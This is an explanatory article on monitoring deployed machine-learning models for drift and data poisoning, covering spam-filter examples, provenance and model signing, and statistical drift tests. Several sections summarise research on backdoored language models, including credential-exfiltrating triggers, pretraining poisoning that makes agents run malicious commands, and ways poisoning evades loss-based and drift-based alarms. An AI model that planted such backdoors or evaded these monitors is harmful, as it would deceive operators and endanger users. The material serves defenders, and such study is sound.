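# Detecting drift, abnormal behaviour and data poisoning from a model's outputs, parameters and training records

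## What can go wrong in a deployed model, and what can be watched

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A spam filter, for example, is trained on thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. It learns which words go with which label, then sorts new mail. Its developers' tests before release show how well it handles that month's mail. Afterwards the mail changes, the software around the filter breaks, and occasionally somebody tries to corrupt what the filter learns. Monitoring means measuring the model while it is in use to catch these problems before they do much damage.

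There is no settled way to monitor a deployed model. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that trusted standards for methods and tools were lacking, and that practitioners were often unsure what to measure or what to do when a measurement looked wrong.

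An operator can check three kinds of evidence: the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them; its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts; and its training records, such as data sources, code version, settings and file hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes). Few operators can see all three.

### Who can see what

Some operators freeze their model after training or downloading it, so any later change in the stored parameters is suspicious. But a frozen model can become less accurate as the data it receives changes. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, rotated images of handwritten digits by a further 4 degrees at each step. A model that started at 99% accuracy fell to 46% after 15 steps.

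Many operators therefore retrain on fresh data. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, in a scenario where a firm trains one filter on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it every week or so. Almost everything that can go wrong with a deployed model can go wrong with this filter. The firm can inspect each new batch of training mail and each new version of the parameters, but retraining also lets anyone who can email the firm add to the training data.

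Suppose next that ten firms want a better email filter but will not share their mail with each other. They can use federated learning, in which each firm trains the model on its own mail and sends only the resulting change in parameters to a central server. The server combines the ten changes into a shared model. Its operator can see every update but not the emails used to produce it.

The firm may instead rent its filter from a provider and reach it only through an interface, so that it sends in emails and gets back little more than labels, perhaps with a confidence score. The provider may also replace the model at any time, and Rao and colleagues heard from workshop participants who struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Missing evidence can make problems harder to find. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Success relied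 heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

| Deployment | Outputs | Parameters | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Yes | Yes, and they should never change | Only what someone kept at the time of training |
| Retrained on fresh data | Yes | Yes, for every version | Yes, with new entries at each retraining |
| Trained jointly | Yes, for the shared model | Yes, plus each contributor's update | Partial: contributors keep their own data |
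| Provider's interface | Yes | No | Only what the provider discloses |

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

SpamBayes keeps a score for each word, but most newer models are neural networks, whose parameters are mostly in weight matrices. A weight matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Suppose a network represents an email as a list of 1,000 numbers. One layer multiplies that list by a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which holds a million weights. Each number in the new list is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and the new list becomes the input to the next layer.

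Training such a network from scratch is slow, so developers usually fine-tune an already trained model by continuing its training on new data in small steps. Li and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which takes more than six days to train from scratch and about an hour to fine-tune. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, a record of everything the fine-tuning changed in the model.

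An adapter is a compressed set of changes to a model's weights, stored separately from the base model. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the common type, the new weight matrix is W + BA, where W is the original matrix and B and A are two thin matrices. If B is 1,000 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,000, the adapter stores 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Such small files are easy to share and swap, but an adapter from an unknown source can change the model's behaviour even if the operator has carefully checked the base model.

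### Drift

X is the input (the text of an email), and Y is the correct output (spam or ham). P(X) is the distribution of incoming mail, and P(Y|X) is the probability that an email with a given text is spam.

Data drift is a change in P(X), as when the firm opens an office in Lisbon and a fifth of its mail is suddenly in Portuguese. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), what each class looks like, stays the same. For example, a spam gang sends more, and spam rises from half of all mail to 80%, but each kind of mail reads as it did before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, the firm starts trading in medicines, and emails about cheap pills, which used to be reliably spam, now come from customers.

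Label shift also causes the other two. If an email's words are equally common in spam and ham, its chance of being spam equals spam's share of all mail, so when that share rises from 50% to 80%, the email's chance of being spam does too. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed, although neither spammers nor customers write any differently.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for developers, reserves "concept drift" for cases where P(X) stays the same, while *Frouros* (2022), a paper on a drift-detection library, applies it to any change in P(Y|X), whatever P(X) does. The broader definition is more useful to operators, who rarely see one change without the other. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call all of it concept drift, "real" if it affects P(Y|X) and "virtual" if it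 affects only the inputs. The confusion matters in practice because, according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), many methods that claim to detect concept drift monitor only P(X), so they cannot detect the pill emails if the mix of incoming mail stays the same.

Drift also varies in speed. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish sudden drift (a merger brings in another company's mail on a Monday) from incremental drift, in which the old distribution changes into the new one through intermediate stages, and from gradual drift, in which the two alternate and the old one appears less and less often. Old patterns can also return, as tax-season mail does every year.

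### Poisoning, tampering and ordinary faults

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns, whereas the changes described above can happen without bad intent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal.

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make the model useless. Nelson and colleagues did this to the spam filter SpamBayes with a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends spam containing many ordinary English words (98,568 in the basic version). The firm correctly labels these emails as spam and trains on them, so the filter learns to treat each of those words as slightly stronger evidence of spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping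 it. Vassilev and colleagues note that this kind of poisoning usually shows up in standard accuracy figures because the damage is so broad.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. For example, a contractor could send a firm spam containing a rival's name, products and staff, so that the firm's spam filter learns to block the rival's bid. The firm's other mail would show little sign of the attack. Nelson and colleagues tested this focused attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using 300 attack messages. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email still changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, though that percentage is rough because the sample was small.

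A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. As Li and colleagues define it, the attacker adds the trigger to a fraction of the training examples and gives them all the label he wants. To attack the spam filter, he would plant emails that contain an odd phrase and are labelled "ham", so that later spam with that phrase reaches the inbox. This requires more access than the two attacks above, in which the firm always trained on the attacker's emails as spam. The backdoors that Li and colleagues planted in image classifiers worked at least 99% of the time and left ordinary accuracy intact, but they faded once the poisoning stopped and the model kept learning from clean data. A backdoor in a frozen model doesn't fade this way, because the model has stopped learning. If the model is still learning, an attacker can make the backdoor last longer by poisoning each new batch.

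In the ten-firm scheme, a dishonest member can attack the shared model without tampering with any data. It works out a parameter change that suits its aims and sends it to the server as a malicious update. Attackers usually have to control a large percentage of the members to ruin the model's accuracy. They can also pursue the subtler aim of planting a backdoor, but most backdoors planted this way disappear if the dishonest members stop taking part regularly.

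Somebody with write access to the firm's server can change the model more directly, by editing the stored weights or swapping the adapter for another. The training data will look clean because the attack doesn't change them.

Ordinary faults can also cause a deployed model to fail. A mail-server upgrade might start stripping out the sender's address, a script might swap the two labels, or an engineer might deploy last year's version by mistake. Vassilev and colleagues leave such faults out of their catalogue because no attacker is involved. An operator can't ignore them, since a script that swaps labels and an attacker who flips them can produce exactly the same training set.

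Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning is difficult outside the laboratory because it requires some control over training, but they list a few documented cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious mail would get through. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Every system on their list kept learning from data that outsiders sent it.

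### The parts of an alarm

An alarm consists of a statistic, a reference to compare it with, a threshold, and a response once the statistic crosses the threshold. Nelson and colleagues built one to defend a spam filter against their own attacks. Before letting an email into the training set, they trained small filters with and without it and counted how many legitimate messages in a separate validation set each filter sorted correctly. The statistic is the drop in that count, averaged over five trials, and the reference is the filter trained without the email. Each dictionary-attack email lowered the count by at least 6.8 messages on average, while no ordinary spam email lowered it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between the two figures separated all the attack emails from the ordinary spam. The response was to leave any email that crossed the threshold out of the training set.

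The same alarm failed against the focused attack. The attack's emails harm one future message that is not in the validation set, so the count hardly changes. Adjusting the threshold would not have helped, because the statistic did not measure the damage.

More formal alarms use statistical tests. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the hypothesis that no harmful shift has occurred from nominal conditions, under which the model is known to work well. The method caps the probability of a false alarm and aims for a short detection delay, the time between the start of a change and the alarm. An alarm is a reason to stop the deployment and retrain.

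Each decision has four possible outcomes. Suppose the firm checks 1,000 batches of training mail, 20 of which contain poison:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned batch | 16 (correct alarm) | 4 (miss) | 20 |
| Harmless batch | 49 (false alarm) | 931 (correct silence) | 980 |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless batches that the alarm flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of poisoned batches that it fails to flag, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Because the false alarm rate is a share of harmless batches and not of alarms, it can be only 5% even though 49 of the 65 alarms are false. A lower threshold would mean fewer misses but more false alarms, and where to set it depends on how serious each kind of error is.

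AUC measures how well the statistic separates poisoned batches from harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the fraction of all pairs of one poisoned and one harmless batch in which the poisoned batch has the higher score, with ties counting as half. With 20 poisoned and 980 harmless batches there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs, so a count of 18,032 gives an AUC of 0.92. A statistic that ranks batches at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

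### Deviation and cause

An alarm measures deviation from a reference, but the size of the deviation is a poor guide to its cause, which is what the firm wants to know. *Failing Loudly* (2018) points out that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. The Lisbon office alters a fifth of the mail and may do no harm, while the dictionary attack needs only 1% of the messages. Whether a deviation looks small also depends on the statistic. At 2% of the messages, the dictionary attack added about seven times as many words as the original training set contained, so an alarm on word counts would have caught an attack that an alarm on message counts could miss.

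One remedy is to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, and that distinguishing input shifts from label shifts does not serve this purpose. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) accordingly tracks changes in the model's errors. But counting errors requires the correct answers, and in the spam filter these are missing where they matter, because users rarely open the spam folder and so nobody reports the bid that ended up there.

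*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns models for tabular data, shows that the loss of accuracy depends on how many inputs have moved into the region where the model makes mistakes, and that no statistic can measure this without labels (the correct answers). The paper's experiments support this. A detector of distributional change avoided false alarms on only half of the benign shifts, on average. Adding a second signal, a drop in the model's own confidence, raised that to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The second signal did not help with one shift in bank marketing data, where the model's confidence collapsed even though the shift was benign.

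An attacker can make this even harder by imitating drift. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors cannot tell a real change from a coherent false one created by poisoned data, because they measure how much two distributions differ without examining what the new data contain. Backdoors pose a similar problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

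The cause of a change matters because drift and poisoning call for conflicting responses. Retraining on recent data corrects drift but is about the worst response to poisoning. Many systems that learn from a stream of data nevertheless retrain automatically. They start storing recent examples at a first warning, and when the drift signal follows, they replace the old model with one trained on those examples. If the examples came from an attacker, the new model is trained on the attacker's data. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same vulnerability in industrial control systems, where operators regularly retrain attack detectors to follow the plant's normal drift. An attacker who mimics the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore the real attack later.

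## Keeping training records and choosing a reference

Suppose the firm notices in September that its spam filter lets through mail it would have blocked in the spring. To find out why, it needs to know which emails the current version learned from, what code trained it and how the spring version scored on the same test. The firm can rarely reconstruct these facts later, so it has to save them whenever it trains or releases a model. Many alarms also use the saved values as their reference.

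### What to record

In AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, the cloud provider advises its customers to log who changed the training data, what they changed and when. It also recommends keeping old versions of the data and the model, so that a firm can go back to one that worked. A fuller record would contain the following:

| Record | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Source of each example, with counts and label shares for each source | A broken feed, mislabelled data, a flood of mail from one sender |
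| Code version, software packages and settings | A changed script, a tampered package, a mistyped setting |
| Random seed | Differences between two runs that are due to chance |
| Loss and gradient-norm curves | Corrupted batches, unstable training |
| Evaluation results on a fixed test set | A broad fall in accuracy, the wrong version in use |
| File hashes | Any change to a file since someone hashed it |
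| Signatures | A file that did not come from the expected publisher |

An investigation can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. In one setting they repeated the training with four seeds, and the backdoor fired on between 23% and 99.7% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the seed. An investigator who reran a suspect training job with a new seed might therefore get a nearly harmless model and wrongly clear the data.

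Evaluation results are the least useful part of the record for detecting backdoors, because an ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples. Accuracy on clean data stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% for all of them, so it couldn't be used to identify which adapters had a working backdoor.

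### Hashes and signatures

Changing even one weight in a billion completely changes a file's hash. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The firm can therefore hash the filter's weights on release day, store the result on another machine and compare it with a fresh hash before each restart. Unlike most alarms, this check needs no threshold, because any mismatch means the file has changed. The cause may still be innocent, such as a damaged download or an update that an engineer forgot to log.

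A hash doesn't protect a file if an attacker can replace both the file and the stored hash. Publishers therefore sign the hash with a private key that only they hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, explains how this works for a model, which usually consists of several files. The publisher hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest and signs the list. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. An attacker with a leaked private key could sign a malicious model, so some publishers use certificates that expire soon after signing.

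CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends verifying the signature just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. But this check doesn't protect the copy in memory, which is the one the server runs. An intruder on the server or a faulty memory chip can change that copy and leave the file intact.

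The firm can guard against this by hashing the weights in memory at intervals. The software may convert the weights to a different number format as it loads them, so the bytes in memory may not match those on disk. The firm should therefore take the reference hash straight after a trusted load. An intruder with full control of the server could still make the checking program report the expected hash.

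Model signing is new but already in use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a standard format that covers weights, settings and even datasets in one signed manifest. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the format's integration into Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site.

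These signatures show who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If the firm's own code trains the filter on dictionary-attack emails, the firm will sign the damaged filter and every later signature check will pass.

### Tracing the training data

To extend this protection to the data, a firm has to record where the data came from and what happened to it on the way (its provenance). *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposed a system that does this with signed manifests for datasets, training software and finished models. Links between the manifests let a user trace a model back to its original sources. Before training, the developer hashes the data and software again and stops if the hashes have changed.

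This detects changes made to a dataset after its creator has signed it, and tampering with a software package on its way to the developer. Both are realistic dangers, since Stokes and colleagues point out that datasets circulate widely, rarely with more than a weak hash on a website to identify them. But the method can't detect poison that was already in the data when its creator signed it. The dictionary-attack emails have good provenance in this sense, because they arrived from outside and the firm stored them unaltered.

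A record of sources can also be too coarse. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites and waits for developers to collect the pages as training text. In a large web crawl, 3.4% of pages had comments. The researchers simulated the attack by replacing these comments with their own text. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that held them passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of one major training set. A provenance record that lists only web addresses would attribute each planted comment to the site's owner, who may be trustworthy.

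A signature also does not prove that a provenance claim is true. If a developer signs a statement that a model learned only from dataset D, the signature shows who made the statement. CoSAI accepts this limit. Recipients who discover a false claim can stop trusting whoever signed it. An auditor could test the claim directly by repeating part of the training from the saved data, code, seed and intermediate copies of the model, then checking whether the weights match. The auditor would have to accept an approximate match, because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, and would need access to the data, which developers often keep secret. Even a successful test would prove only that the model learned from D, not that D is free of poison.

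### Alarms on the training run

Some problems show up during training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The gradient contains one number for each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the gradient's numbers. It measures how steeply the loss on a batch of examples changes with the weights.

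A simple alarm compares the loss and gradient norm at each step with their medians over the previous few hundred steps, and fires if either is, say, five times its median. It can reveal a corrupted file, a numerical error or a setting that makes the parameter updates too large. A batch of unusual but harmless text can also set it off, so the record should list the examples in each batch.

Breaking the figures down by source makes a fault at one source easier to detect. Suppose ten offices each contribute 1,000 emails to the training set, half of them labelled spam. If a fault at one office raises its share of spam labels from 50% to 80%, the overall share rises only from 50% to 53%, which could pass for ordinary weekly variation.

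Label shares can also stay the same when the labels are wrong. If a script at that office swaps every label, half of its emails will still be labelled spam. But the existing filter's predictions will differ from nearly all of the office's labels, so the loss on its emails will jump. A firm should therefore track both label shares and loss for each source, and measure the loss before it trains on the new emails, because afterwards the filter may have learned the wrong labels.

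A careful poisoner can avoid these alarms. In the four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, the final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, although one run produced an almost perfect backdoor and another a weak one. The loss alone would have given no reason to prefer one model to another.

### The 250-document study

The hardest test for such overall statistics is an attack that poisons a tiny share of the data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of such attacks, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and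 double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model would have to choose between at each step. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

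Larger models train on more text, so the same 250 documents made up a smaller share of it. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If a developer left 0.1% of the larger model's training text unverified, that would be more than 600 times as much text as the attack needed.

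The average loss can't reveal this attack, as a rough calculation shows. A language model that guesses evenly among 200,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 12 per token, so it is generous to assume that each poisoned token adds 10. Even then, the average over the whole run of the 13-billion-parameter model would rise by only 0.000016. In a single batch of 4 million tokens, one poisoned document would add about 0.004, which the ordinary variation between batches would probably hide. The gradient norm is diluted in the same way, because the gradient is also an average over the batch.

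Testing the finished model on clean text is no better. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on text with known shares of random corruption and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed Δ = Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Suppose 1% of poison raises perplexity by 2%. The share in the 13-billion-parameter model was about 6,000 times smaller, so the rise would be about 0.0003% with a = 1, and less than 0.03% even with a = 0.5. The formula comes from experiments with far more poison than this, so the exact figures are unreliable, but it gives no reason to expect a noticeable rise.

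Anthropic stressed that the 250-document result is limited to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, the backdoor slowly weakened as training on clean text continued.

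Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning survives later training on clean data. They planted about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, and then used clean data to train the models to run commands on a user's computer. The planted documents were ordinary prose, such as notes on software changes, that linked file paths containing a company's name to a malicious download command. In the finished 4-billion-parameter model, 92.7% of requests with such a path produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

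With fewer documents, the attack almost stopped working. At 2,500 documents, a different trigger, a rare string of characters, produced the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single run. So 250 documents are enough to cause gibberish but probably not a complex action that has to survive later training. The number of poisoned documents still seems to predict danger better than their percentage of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, and backdoors commonly succeeded from about 1,000.

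It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that their attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that later training on clean data removed more of that preference from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while models ten or more times larger kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different kinds of behaviour, so neither result settles what would happen in a much larger commercial model.

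### Scoring each example

Averages hide a few hundred documents, but scoring each document separately would probably catch the gibberish in the 250-document attack, because random text has a very high loss. This works less well against fluent text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags examples with unusually high perplexity. With a false alarm rate below 5%, the filter found 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others.

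The poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones. When the researchers ranked examples by their loss under a partly trained model, treating high loss as suspicious, the AUC was 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on the other two. The poisoned examples nearly always had the lower loss, so flagging low losses instead would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) explains that models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, but that some clean examples have equally low losses, so no fixed threshold separates the groups exactly. An operator should examine both ends of the ranking and expect to find harmless examples at each.

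Other filters use the text or the gradient of each example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of abnormal text and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, because the attackers had written normal, relevant questions and answers. *GradSentry* (2026) proposes measuring how widely an example's gradient is spread across different directions. The theory is that a poisoned example has to teach the model two things at once, so its gradient is spread across more directions than a clean example's.

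### Frozen and rolling references

These records are useful only if the firm compares new values with the right old ones. A frozen reference, such as the filter's results in the month of its release, stays the same until someone replaces it. A rolling reference, such as the average of the previous seven days, moves forward with time.

Suppose the filter blocks 50% of incoming mail on release day, and the rate then rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. On day 60 it is 56%. The rolling reference, the average of the previous week, is 55.6%, so the difference is 0.4 points, the same as on day 20 or day 200. The difference from the frozen reference, the release-day rate, is 6 points. If the alarm fires at differences above 2 points, it fires on day 21 with the frozen reference and never with the rolling one. An attacker who knows that the firm uses a rolling reference can therefore change the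 filter as much as they like without triggering the alarm, as long as they do it slowly.

A frozen reference also has a drawback, because harmless changes accumulate. When the Lisbon office opens, the share of Portuguese mail rises from almost nothing to 20% and stays there. A weekly rolling reference shows a difference of 20 percentage points on the first day, but the difference disappears within about a week as the new mail enters the average. The frozen reference still shows 20 points a year later. Staff will learn to ignore that alarm and may then miss a real problem that triggers it.

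Frozen test sets go out of date in the same way. Once the firm starts trading in medicines, a test set from the previous year will penalise a filter that correctly delivers emails about pills. Unless someone corrects the old labels, a good new version will look worse than the one it replaces.

The two kinds of reference therefore work best together, the rolling one for sudden changes and the frozen one for slow ones. Both are also useful for checking new releases. AWS recommends comparing each new model with earlier versions on the same test data. If the firm compares each release only with the previous one, and ten releases in a row each lose 0.3 points of accuracy, an alarm set at a 1-point drop will never fire, even though the tenth release is 3 points worse than the original. So the firm should also test each release against the oldest version it still trusts.

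Either kind of reference can become contaminated with the problem it should help to detect. This happens automatically with a rolling reference, because poisoned mail that raises no alarm this week becomes part of next week's reference. It happens with a frozen reference if an attack is already under way when the reference is created or replaced. The firm can reduce the risk by waiting a few weeks before adding new data to a reference, leaving out any period with an unexplained alarm, and keeping old references to compare with new ones.

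Comparing a model with a reference version won't reveal poisoning that was already in the reference. If a firm downloads a language model that its developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web text, the first version the firm sees already contains the backdoor. If later versions still have it, the backdoor won't show up as a change from the reference.

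## Testing inputs and outputs for change

With a trusted reference, the firm can test whether this week's mail, or the filter's handling of it, differs from the reference by more than chance would explain. It first has to choose a variable to compare and a window, the batch of recent data used in each comparison.

### Choosing a variable and a window

The variable can be an input, such as the length or language of an email, or an output, such as the spam probability that the filter assigns. Inputs help locate the source of a change, but a model may have thousands of them, and many changes in them are harmless. Outputs are fewer and closer to what the firm cares about. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes comparing either the full set of class probabilities or a single number taken from each set, such as the highest probability. A single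 number is easier to plot but can hide a change. If the filter used to be 90% sure that certain emails were spam and is now 90% sure that they are legitimate, the highest probability is still 90%.

Averages can also hide change. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) warn banks against monitoring only the average predicted risk of default, because one change among customers can raise it while another lowers it.

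A larger window reveals smaller changes but delays the alarm. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) showed this by raising the share of male patients in chest X-ray data. Their test detected an increase of 40% with 4,000 images per window, but none of the increases they tried with 500. A large radiology provider may need days to collect 4,000 X-rays, and a small one may need months. The firm's windows should also cover whole weeks, or the usual difference between weekday and weekend mail will set off the alarm.

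A test usually produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The standard tests in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) all assume that the cases in each window are independent, but mail violates this assumption. A newsletter sent to 400 employees is counted as 400 pieces of evidence instead of one, so low p-values become too common.

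A permutation test calculates the p-value by shuffling the data instead of using the textbook formula. The firm pools the two windows, splits the pool at random many times and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) uses 1,000 random splits to get p-values for small batches of hospital predictions. Shuffling individual emails would still separate those from the same newsletter mailing, so the firm should shuffle whole mailings or whole days.

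### Three common tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test suits a single continuous variable, such as the spam score. Let F(z) be the share of emails that score z or lower. The statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

D = max |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|, over all values of z

If 30% of the reference emails and 38% of this week's score 0.2 or lower, and the gap is no wider at any other score, D is 0.08. When nothing has changed, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) only 5% of the time, where n and m are the numbers of emails in the two windows. That limit is 0.061 for two windows of 1,000 emails and 0.19 for two windows of 100, so a D of 0.08 counts as a change only with the larger windows. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the values need a natural order, which rules out categories such as the sender's country.

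Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new customers still resemble those in the data behind a credit-scoring model. It works on categories, or on a score cut into bins. If qⱼ is the reference share of category j and pⱼ the current share, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. PSI is infinite if a category is empty in only one of the two windows, so the firm should merge rare categories before calculating it.

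Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many variables at once, for example the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents emails. If nothing has changed, an email from this week should be as similar to the reference emails, on average, as to others from this week. A function called a kernel measures similarity. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical emails and close to 0 for very different ones. The statistic is

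MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the current window − 2 × average k between the two

A permutation test then gives the p-value. MMD compares every pair of emails, so ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as long.

MMD can detect changes that tests on single variables miss. Suppose half of all emails are in Portuguese and half have attachments, with no relation between the two. If attachments later appear only on Portuguese emails, both shares can stay at half even though the combination has changed. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tried multi-column tests on a table of 137.5 million rows behind the recommendation system of Trendyol, an online retailer. A fast approximation of MMD and another multi-column test both became unreliable when the simulated drift flipped only 0.29% to 0.57% of cases. Several of the poisoning attacks described earlier changed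 an even smaller share of the data.

MMD can also be worse than a simple test when only one variable changes. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, shifted the ages in a census dataset by up to 20 years. The KS test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days, while MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing. The 13 unchanged variables probably outweighed the changed one in the distances MMD uses to compare cases.

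| Test | Suitable data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KS | One ordered, continuous variable | Flags trivial changes in large windows |
| PSI | Categories or binned scores | Exceeds its usual lines by chance in small windows |
| MMD | Many variables together | Slow, and sensitive to the choice of kernel |

### Size and statistical significance

Suppose the filter can deliver an email, quarantine it or hold it for a person to review. In the reference month, the shares were 70%, 20% and 10%. This week, among 10,000 emails, they are 60%, 25% and 15%. The chi-square test is the usual significance test for counts in categories. It adds up (observed − expected)²/expected across the categories.

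| Outcome | Reference | Current | Part of PSI | Part of chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 70% | 60% | 0.015 | 143 |
| Quarantined | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 125 |
| Held for review | 10% | 15% | 0.020 | 250 |
| Total | | | 0.047 | 518 |

The PSI of 0.047 is less than half the customary threshold of 0.1. The chi-square statistic has 2 degrees of freedom, because two of the shares determine the third, and it would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. Its value here is 518, far too large to be explained by chance. This calculation treats the reference shares as exact. If they came from another sample of 10,000 emails, the statistic would be about 232, still far above 5.99.

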